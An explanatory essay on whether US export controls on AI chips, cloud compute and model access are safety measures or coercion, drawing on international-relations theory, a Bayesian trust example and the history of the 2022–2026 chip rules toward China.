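# When AI safety controls on chips, cloud and models are read abroad as coercion

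## What are chip, cloud and model-access controls, and why use them for safety?

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced new curbs on foreign access to advanced AI chips, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The next day China's foreign ministry denounced them as economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). On 19 November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

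The curbs work by denying access. Advanced AI depends on a few inputs from a few firms, and a government with authority over those firms can decide who gets them. A stage of a supply chain that only a few actors control is called a chokepoint. AI has three: the chips, the cloud services that rent out the chips' computing power (or "compute"), and the finished models. Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems, want governments to use these chokepoints to prevent it. Governments whose countries face such controls often suspect that the real aim is to hold them back or make them obey.

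### How an export control works

The usual legal tool is the export control, a law under which certain goods, software or technology may go to foreign places or people only with a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules and decides on licences. BIS can also require a licence for re-exports (shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of hands within a single foreign country), even when no American takes part in the deal. This is roughly what Chinese officials mean when they complain of long-arm jurisdiction.

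A destination control requires a licence for any shipment to a listed country. An end-use control requires one when the exporter learns that the buyer will use the item for a specified purpose. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need licences, and it can send one company an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular export now requires permission. The November rule combines the first two methods. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule puts an end-use control on chips for data centres that serve companies from "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also puts a destination control on five third countries, meaning states that are not the main target but feel the effects.

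### Chips, cloud and models

Chips are the narrowest chokepoint. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), using figures from 2020 to 2023, reports that Nvidia, an American company, had over 90% of the market for the main type of data-centre AI chip. TSMC of Taiwan did about 90% of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips, and Samsung did the rest. TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. To control this supply, the US government therefore needs either to secure the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands or to apply its own law abroad.

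A government can write a chip rule quickly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department used an "interim final" rule and a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice and public comment. The curbs took effect three days after their release. The practical effect is slower, because such a rule stops future deliveries while chips already in place keep working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes chips that report their location and need regular cryptographic permission to keep running, so that permission could be withdrawn after a sale.

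The obvious problem with chip controls is smuggling, since a buyer in a third country can obtain chips under a valid licence and send them on. A government can easily reverse a ban in law, but the customers may not return. AsiaOne reported that Bessent sees few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, while China builds its own chip industry.

A company that cannot import chips can rent them over the internet. Rules about shipments do not cover these rentals because the chips stay where they are. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, quotes the US congressman Michael Lawler making this complaint about access "through the cloud". The data-centre operator can disconnect a customer at once and reconnect them just as fast, without moving any hardware. A few large providers dominate the business,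 though smaller operators in places such as Malaysia also rent out American chips.

Cloud controls are hard to apply because a shell company or foreign subsidiary may sign the contract, hiding the real customer. Governments therefore use know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require providers to verify their customers and sometimes to report customers' activity. Customers who object to these checks may look for a provider with less strict ones.

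Developers can also control access to the models themselves. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers under their control and sell access to them, so they can shut out a user as quickly as a cloud provider can. The United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Access to an open-weight model can't be cut off this way, because its developer has published the file. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Model access is probably the quickest of the three controls to impose, but also the hardest to maintain.

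### The safety argument

The argument for using these powers against catastrophe runs as follows.

1. The most dangerous capabilities will appear first in models that take enormous amounts of compute to train.
2. Governments can find compute, withhold it, measure it and trace it back to a few makers.
3. So a government, or a group of governments, that controls compute can monitor, slow or stop dangerous development.

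There is good evidence for the first step, that more compute produces greater general ability. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that OpenAI used about 2×10²¹ arithmetic operations to train GPT-2 and 2×10²⁵ to train GPT-4, ten thousand times as many. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. It is a further assumption that models become more dangerous as their general ability grows. It seems reasonable that skill at designing pathogens or breaking into computers would rise along with other skills, but Sastry and colleagues allow that a specialised model, such as one for military use, may be dangerous after fairly little training.

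The second step is the core of their paper. Compute is *detectable*, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings with huge power supplies. They cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is *excludable*, because whoever has the chips can keep others from using them, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. It is *quantifiable*, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Few firms make the chips. Data, algorithms and talent meet these criteria less well. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, because algorithms are ideas and ideas are easy to copy.

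Cloud providers could report very large training runs, and regulators could examine any model above a compute threshold, as the EU's AI Act and a former US executive order provided. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a more sweeping "pause button" that combines export controls, a worldwide chip registry, customer checks and limits built into the hardware.

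These controls all target training. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that training is easier to police than harmful use, because a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Inspectors might keep track of the large clusters, but they have little hope of watching every small one.

The same ratio suggests that the argument weakens with time. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the low rate and under 3×10²² at the high rate, so a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it either way. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, which *Beyond Training* (2026) treats as a separate loophole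 because it uses no extra training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives a less flattering reason for compute's popularity with officials, which is that they already know how to license and inspect physical goods such as chips. That could well be true. Compute controls may still be useful, but people should be slower to assume that what they can measure is what is dangerous. Sastry and colleagues themselves suggest that these controls may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does.

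A larger, non-technical gap is that the three steps don't specify who should hold the controls or whom they should bind. An AI system that escapes human control is a danger wherever it is built, so the argument supports limits on every leading developer, including American ones. Barnett accepts this, and in his plan states apply the limits at home and submit to international verification, because a state that held back alone would risk falling behind its rivals. An export control is narrower, since it reduces the compute available in other countries but leaves the exporter's own companies free to train what they like. That may still help if it keeps dangerous tools from reckless users, or if the leading country uses the time it gains to be more cautious, but these are additional premises that a foreign government has no particular reason to accept.

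### The comparison with uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, and quantity matters for both because more fissile material allows a bigger explosion and more compute allows a more capable model. The chip supply is, if anything, more concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, controls goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, by Belfield's count, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

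The comparison between chips and uranium has some small flaws. For example, chips give off no radiation, so border guards can't detect them the way they detect uranium. Sastry and colleagues point out a serious flaw. A group that steals a bomb design still has to get the uranium, and historically the design alone has often been too little, but a group that obtains a copy of a model's weights can skip training, the stage that needed all the compute. Chip controls therefore protect against a dangerous model only until someone has trained one and lost control of the weights.

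### Four motives for one rule

A government may restrict chips to prevent a catastrophe. It may also want to deny AI to a rival's armed forces and spies, keep its own economy and companies ahead, or win concessions from those who need licences.

The motives lead to different policies once the other side changes its behaviour. Suppose China imposed strict safety rules on its AI developers and let foreign inspectors confirm that the rules worked. Somebody who had backed the chip curbs purely to prevent a catastrophe would want to relax them. Somebody worried about the Chinese military would ask about the army's data centres. Somebody who cared about the American lead would keep the curbs, and perhaps tighten them if Chinese models were doing well. Somebody who wanted to use the curbs as leverage in negotiations would ask what else China would offer.

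In practice officials seldom have to choose between these aims, as the November rule shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule on the grounds that AI could help military and intelligence work, and its examples include weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Weapons of mass destruction are clearly a catastrophic risk, but loss of human control over AI is not among the examples. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) partly because it would protect America's lead in the AI race. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), includes the agency's standing mission statement,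 which lists US "strategic technology leadership" among its goals. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The rule also gives the US bargaining power by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to keep the purposes separate. They direct their chip controls at "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, and argue that the great powers, including China, share an interest in such controls. They cover competition between the great powers in a separate chapter, with separate tools. But they also expect a country's stock of AI chips to become a measure of its economic power, and if they are right, even a control meant only for safety makes its target poorer.

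### What kinds of cooperation are at stake

"Safety cooperation" covers arrangements that require very different amounts of trust. A hotline for AI incidents requires little, because each side agrees to pick up the phone and neither has to reveal much. Trump and Xi agreed on something of this sort in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A shared principle, such as the one about humans in military decisions, is also easy to announce but hard for outsiders to check.

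Joint testing is more demanding, because testers have to disclose their methods and sometimes the weaknesses they find. Belfield describes a network of government AI safety institutes that in 2024 included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and several others, but not China. He hopes that such a network could grow into an international agency with inspectors, and that access to advanced chips could be the reward for accepting inspectors.

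Verified limits on development are the most demanding form of control. Under the plan Barnett analyses, states would ban training runs above a threshold, move their large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let rivals verify all of this. Military sites would be contentious, and so would smuggled chips, since a state can't prove that it has no unrecorded hardware.

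Barnett also sorts the ways governments could lose the option of restraint by how easily they could recover it. He classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and a refusal by states to accept verification as reversible. Diplomats might later repair resentment abroad over tough controls, but in his scheme a refusal could do permanent harm before then. When states refuse verification, chips become harder to track and research limits may fail, and the refusal can lead directly to someone developing the dangerous model.

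## Why might a safety measure be read as coercion?

Coercion means using harm, or the threat of harm, to change another state's behaviour or keep that state weak, and denying a state access to something valuable is a form of harm. A control can fit this description even if the government imposing it cares only about preventing a catastrophe. Suppose the United States refused chips to every country that would not admit safety inspectors. It would be using coercion to pursue safety. So a foreign government learns fairly little about the motive from being unable to buy chips. It has to judge from the outside whether the ban would end if the danger did.

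### Power over hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that economic networks tend to become more lopsided as they grow. Many scholars had expected globalisation to spread power, because countries that all depend on each other could not coerce a partner without also hurting themselves. But a newcomer to a network usually connects to whoever already has the most connections, since that is where the customers and the low costs are, and a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. These hubs are mainly in rich countries, above all the United States, and it is hard to leave one unless everybody else leaves too.

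Companies build these hubs to make money, and states discover their political uses later. A state can use a hub against others if it has both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman call this "weaponized interdependence". The state can collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the *panopticon effect*, or it can limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

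The power to gather information through a network and the power to cut others off from it don't always go together. The United States and its allies could use both on SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, as long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could gather information without anyone's consent, but in 2019 it had no domestic institutions that could order another country cut off.

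The theory fits AI well. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are hubs, and export control law gives the US government the kind of authority over chips that it lacked over the internet. A chip ban uses the chokepoint effect, while a rule requiring cloud providers to report on their customers uses the panopticon effect. A foreign government may therefore dislike the reporting rule even though it takes nothing away from anybody.

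The theory explains where the power comes from but not why a state uses it. A state that feared engineered pandemics and a state that wanted its rivals to stay poor could issue the same order to the same company. A serious purpose also does not guarantee that other states will accept a measure. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms even if they had no presence in the United States. Allies complained even though the sanctions concerned nuclear weapons. Farrell and Newman recount that France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

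### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is an older explanation of why good intentions may not help. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements between them. Each state must look after its own security, and many of the ways of doing so make other states less secure. The dilemma hardly arises inside a country, where people can protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows.

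Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and isolate colonies. Jervis writes that the navy was an instrument of coercion whether Britain "intended it or not". The Germans recognized this coercive power, which the British tended to overlook.

An office that licenses chip exports is in much the same position. If it can stop a dangerous training run in another country, it can also keep that country's banks and hospitals from getting the computing power they want. Officials may sincerely promise to block only dangerous training runs, but they would still be able to cut off banks and hospitals too. Jervis adds that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others. This probably makes matters worse, because officials who know they mean well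 are likely to take foreign resistance as a sign that the other side has something to hide.

The dilemma is weaker when defensive measures look different from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other. Diplomats between the wars argued about whether anyone could tell the difference. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain thought a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some cases were clear even without a sharp line between the two. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. A fort may shelter an attacking army, but it cannot advance into enemy territory, so a state that relies mostly on forts poses little threat. A safety control would resemble a fort if it were good at stopping dangerous projects and had little other use. A limit on training that applied to every developer in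 the world would come fairly close, but a list of countries that may not buy chips would not.

How a country reads a safety measure also depends on how vulnerable it is. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states which can survive being cheated can wait and see. A country that rents all its computing power from American companies therefore has more reason to assume the worst about American motives than one with its own chip industry, even if nobody has threatened it yet.

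### Is AI a race or a stag hunt?

Jervis illustrates the problem with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who suspects that another will chase a rabbit should chase one too, since otherwise he may get nothing. The hunters can therefore fail to catch the stag even though they all want it most.

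The philosophers Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think that a stag hunt describes AI better than a race does. A race needs a prize that only one side can have. A company can refuse someone access to its model, but one person's use of a model does not use it up, and anybody can run the published models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For Babic and Wong, the stag includes commercial benefits and the avoidance of shared disasters, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. They fear that a breakdown in communication would create mistrust, which would lead to such mistakes.

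This argument is persuasive about accidents, from which neither side gains, but less so about power. Models may be copied without limit, but the supply of chips is limited and military advantage is relative. In a stag hunt, each player prefers joint success to getting ahead alone. If a government would rather be far ahead than accept limits along with its rival, it is playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does (at least if they play only once). Governments cannot observe each other's preferences, so a country facing chip controls may not know which game it is in.

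### Trust as a belief

Kydd starts from this uncertainty in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He treats trust as a belief about whether another state is trustworthy, meaning that it prefers to return cooperation, or untrustworthy, meaning that it prefers to exploit it. One state trusts another when it thinks the other is sufficiently likely to be trustworthy, and evidence can raise or lower that probability.

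Promises are poor evidence that a state is trustworthy because an untrustworthy state can make them just as easily, which is why game theorists call them "cheap talk". A costly signal is an action that a trustworthy state would take but that would require too great a sacrifice from an untrustworthy one. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that such signals can succeed only if trustworthy states are willing to run greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Its main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who took a series of dramatic steps to disengage from Europe, often without waiting for the West to reciprocate. An expansionist leader would not have done this, and even very suspicious Western observers eventually changed their minds.

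Kydd argues that most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. A government that regards American chip controls as coercion could likewise be right. Kydd also argues that strong states can promote cooperation only if they are relatively trustworthy, so a large lead in chips would not by itself let the United States organise a safety agreement.

*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* points out that costly signals, the actions that would prove a state's good motives, often leave it more exposed to an aggressor. The United States could give China strong evidence of its good motives by selling it unlimited numbers of the best chips, but this would be a disaster if China's intentions were bad.

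Some realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for security and power, doubt that signals can reveal a state's intentions. Rosato (2015), in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, argues that only a handful of people know a great power's real plans, and that they have every reason to keep them secret. Aggressive states try to look peaceful, and even peaceful states may try to look tough to deter attackers. Perfect knowledge of a state's intentions would still become outdated, because leaders are replaced or change their minds. Rosato concludes that the United States and China will compete fiercely if China's rise continues, and that they can say or do little to prevent it.

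Rosato argues convincingly that governments can't be confident about each other's motives. But they may still be able to learn something about them, and some kinds of cooperation may not require confidence. His point about future intentions is harder to answer, and one need not be a realist to accept it. Jervis also observes that leaders cannot bind their successors.

### Five features to check

An outside government can look at several features of a control that should differ, on average, depending on whether the state imposing it wants to prevent a catastrophe or has another aim.

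A government's stated purpose is the easiest evidence to check but usually the least informative, because almost any government would rather talk about safety than about domination. An unflattering aim is more informative, because a government that cared only about safety would have little reason to advertise it. Babic and Wong recall that Trump declared in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the American chip controls as explicitly designed to safeguard an American advantage in AI.

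An observer can also ask whether the rule targets conduct and capability or nationality. A ban on training models above a certain size without safety tests targets capability, while a ban on selling a chip to anyone in certain countries targets nationality. Targeting by nationality raises the suspicion of coercion but is far from proving it. A state that can't inspect foreign data centres may use nationality as a crude substitute for conduct and capability, and some governments may be more likely than others to misuse AI.

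Whether the controlling state binds its own firms is probably the best test of the five. If the United States made American developers obey the limits it wanted for everybody else, it would give up money and perhaps some of its lead, which a state seeking dominance would hate to do. This would also be a less dangerous way to show good intentions than giving chips to a rival. The United States would still need to convince foreigners that it enforced the limits, since a rule that regulators ignored would not show good intentions.

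Consultation demands less of a government than self-restraint, but it takes time and means listening to objections. An agency may also have a legitimate reason to avoid it, since buyers who hear about a ban in advance will stockpile chips. The US Commerce Department's decision to skip public comment on the November curbs is therefore weak evidence about its motives. A refusal to discuss the rule with affected governments afterwards would be stronger evidence, because the rule would no longer need to be kept secret.

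The last feature is whether the state trades the control for money or concessions. A chip that is too dangerous to sell is still too dangerous when the seller's government gets a share of the price, so a waiver for a fee (such as the 25% charge on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China) suggests that danger was not the main concern. But this depends on what the state gets in return, because a state motivated by safety would want to let a country have chips if it accepted inspectors.

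### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how such evidence might affect cooperation. The controller is the state that imposes the control, and the observer is the government trying to understand it. At first, the observer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the controller is motivated by safety.

The controller then announces a ban that targets countries by nationality. The observer reckons that a safety-motivated controller would do this with probability 0.6 and any other controller with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the new belief is

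(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40.

Later the controller waives the ban for a fee. The observer gives this a probability of 0.1 from a safety-motivated controller and 0.4 from any other:

(0.40 × 0.1) / (0.40 × 0.1 + 0.60 × 0.4) = 0.04 / 0.28 ≈ 0.14.

The fee does more damage than the ban because it is stronger evidence that the controller has motives other than safety. The fee is four times as likely to come from a controller with other motives as from one motivated by safety, while a ban that targets by nationality is only one and a half times as likely.

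Now suppose the controller proposes a hotline for AI emergencies. The observer gains 1 if the controller honours the arrangement and loses 0.1 in wasted effort if it does not. Assume for now that a safety-motivated controller honours its agreements and any other controller breaks them. If the observer believes with probability *p* that the controller is safety-motivated, it should accept when *p* − 0.1 × (1 − *p*) is above zero, or when *p* is above about 0.09. At 0.14, the observer should still accept, though only by a small margin.

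A mutual limit on AI development has higher stakes. The observer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Controller complies | Controller does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Observer complies | 4 | 0 |
| Observer does not comply | 3 | 1 |

This is a stag hunt, since the best outcome for the observer is that both comply. Complying is worth 4*p* on average, and not complying is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so complying is better only if *p* is above 0.5. When *p* is 0.14, complying is worth 0.57 and not complying 1.29, so the observer refuses. Distrust can therefore block limits on development while leaving hotlines possible.

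The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War with similarly little trust. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides benefited if Soviet weapons did not go off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

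The result depends on the observer's starting probability. After the same ban and fee, an observer that began at 0.9 ends at 0.60 and would still accept the limit, while one that began at 0.2 ends at 0.04 and would refuse even the hotline. The same American rule could therefore leave a close ally willing to negotiate limits and a rival unwilling to talk.

To regain trust, the observer in the example needs to raise its belief that the controller is motivated by safety from 0.14 to above 0.5. That takes evidence more than six times as likely to come from a safety-motivated controller as from any other. A speech about safety would raise the belief only to 0.15, because both types are likely to give one, with probabilities of perhaps 0.95 for the safety-motivated type and 0.9 for the other. Binding limits on the controller's own companies might be strong enough evidence.

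Inspections can also help by reducing the damage from being cheated. If early detection raised the observer's payoff for complying alone from 0 to 0.5, the threshold for the limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. This is one of the remedies Jervis proposes in general terms, and it works without changing anyone's opinion of the controller.

### Where the calculation fails

The example allows only two types of controller, but real governments have mixed motives. It also assumes that a controller keeps its agreements if and only if it is motivated by safety. This is doubtful for the hotline, because even a government that wants only to win the AI race has good reason to avoid an accidental war. The observer may therefore have more reason to accept a hotline than the calculation implies.

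For limits on development, the calculation is probably too optimistic, because a safety-motivated controller might break the agreement out of distrust of the observer. If such a controller had only a 0.8 chance of complying, the observer would need to believe with a probability above 0.625 that the controller was motivated by safety. If the observer valued getting ahead at 5 instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the observer would do better to break a one-off agreement however much it trusted the controller.

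Rosato's point that intentions can change raises a similar problem. Suppose a safety-motivated government has a one-in-ten chance each year of being permanently replaced by one with other aims. An observer who is certain today that the controller is safety-motivated should put the chance that it still will be at 0.59 after five years and under 0.5 after seven. Hotlines would remain workable for a long time despite this decline, but a lasting limit would need some protection against a change of government.

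The arithmetic also treats the ban and the fee as separate pieces of evidence. If controllers that target by nationality also tend to sell waivers, whatever their motives, the observer has partly counted the same fact twice and is therefore too suspicious.

But leaders may not revise their beliefs in this way at all. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American leaders judged the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany. The evidence fitted a psychological account, in which leaders pay selective attention, better than it fitted theories of rational signalling. Leaders sometimes ignored costly signals and gave more weight to vivid ones, such as impressions from personal meetings. On this account, people who already distrust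 an adversary are likely to explain away a reassuring gesture as a trick or a product of domestic politics. People abroad might therefore barely notice careful limits on American companies but remember when a service stopped working.

Finally, a government may call a measure coercive without believing it. The accusation can rally the public at home, encourage other countries to buy from different suppliers, or improve the government's position in negotiations. Accusing another government of coercion is as easy as claiming to act for safety, so both are equally poor evidence of what a government thinks. Better evidence is a government accepting a disadvantage to act on its suspicion, for example by using worse chips that nobody can cut off, although it might also do that to build up its own industry. China's foreign ministry denounced the November curbs two days before Xi and Trump reached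 their agreement on military AI. China may have deeply distrusted the United States and still accepted a principle that required little of it, or it may have denounced the curbs mainly for effect.

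## How did China read the chip rules, and how did it answer?

The first broad American chip controls took effect on 7 October 2022. The next day Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused the United States of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies and preserve its technological hegemony. In December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. American officials had explained their motives at some length, so readers can check Mao's accusation against what they said.

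### What the United States restricted

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had described the new policy at a technology summit three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Citing the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced the Russians to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, he argued that export controls could be more than a preventive tool because they could impose costs on adversaries and gradually weaken them on the battlefield.

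The Bureau of Industry and Security applied this thinking to China in its October rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required licences to send China advanced chips, or computers containing them, and set a "presumption of denial", meaning the agency would refuse most applications.

A chip fell under the rule if it passed two thresholds. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scores about 5,000. The second was 600 gigabytes per second for the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters for training large models. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which were legal because they exchanged data more slowly than the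 originals, though they calculated about as fast.

In October 2023 the Bureau closed this gap. It dropped the data-exchange test, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip, and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area to catch smaller chips that buyers could combine. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists further changes. The licence requirement, with its presumption of denial, now covered Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo. It also applied to companies headquartered in those places, wherever they operated. Exporters had to notify the government about some chips just below the threshold, and consumer chips got an exemption.

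Three other parts of the 2022 rule probably shaped China's reading as much as the thresholds did. First, a Chinese company that had used certain American software to develop a chip could need an American licence to send its own design out of China, for example to a factory in Taiwan. Second, Americans had to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. Third, when a chip factory in China needed a licence for manufacturing equipment, the Bureau would consider the application on its merits if the factory's owner came from the United States or a partner country, but would presume denial if the owner was Chinese.

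### Was Beijing right about the motives?

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule in its preamble by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and watch its own citizens without regard for their rights. It said China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, made it hard to sell to one without supplying the other. The Bureau also noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

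The danger of a catastrophe from AI itself is almost absent from this list. The closest item is the passage on weapons of mass destruction, where the Bureau cited an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. That concern is about a nuclear-armed rival improving its arsenal, and it would be just as serious if nobody could ever build a dangerous AI model. The omission isn't surprising, because OpenAI released ChatGPT almost eight weeks after the rule took effect, and few governments were yet discussing AI as a possible catastrophe. A year later, the stated concern was still mainly military. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau presented the 2023 changes as restricting chips critical for military advantage.

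Beijing was therefore largely right that the United States wanted to hold back Chinese technology. The Bureau wrote in its regulation that China's ability to make its own most advanced chips would be contrary to American interests, which is close to what Mao alleged. In an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) presented Sullivan's speech as a plan to retain American technological leadership and linked it to a "Cold War mentality".

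The American side had a reasonable reply. The Bureau said it wanted to limit uses of AI that threatened national security or human rights. On this view, Chinese hospitals and software firms were harmed only because the United States could not tell them apart from the army's suppliers. Sullivan said in April 2023 that the restrictions were tailored and were not a technology blockade, and the exemption for consumer chips that October supports him to some extent. But he had made the size of the American lead a goal in itself in an earlier speech, and inspecting a hospital's computers could not satisfy a government with that goal.

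The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 were a security measure with a competitive purpose, and China understood them fairly well, so they are a poor example of a safety measure that foreigners misunderstood. People who fear an AI catastrophe later found their own reasons to value the rules. Some U.S. officials may have privately had such fears from the start, but the Chinese government had to go by what they published.

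### From ban to fee

In April 2025 the Trump administration sent Nvidia a letter stopping sales of the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the 2023 thresholds. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it told Nvidia it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the United States.

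Within eight months, the government went from blocking the H20, whose performance score of about 2,400 is half the 2023 threshold, to approving the H200, whose score of about 15,800 is more than three times that threshold.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. An exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer and that production for China will not displace production for the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The buyer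 must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment.

The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States on their way to China, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. The Bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, which is hard to explain if the main worry is what the firm might do with the chips.

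American officials gave several reasons for selling chips to China. Trump said that sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers while protecting national security. David Sacks, his AI adviser at the time, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which makes competing AI chips and could use the income to catch up. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best ones back. He also said that resuming H20 sales was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the January rule was needed to maintain American technological superiority, and that its conditions would keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's in capability or supply.

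Whether a sale undermines the security justification for controlling a chip depends on the kind of danger. A chip that is dangerous because it helps to design nuclear weapons remains so when someone else owns a better one. But if the danger is that the chip would let the Chinese army draw level with the American one, it becomes safer to sell as American forces get newer chips, and the January rule makes sense. This reasoning, however, is the sliding scale that Sullivan had declared obsolete in 2022, and it means that the United States was managing its lead over China, as Beijing had said all along.

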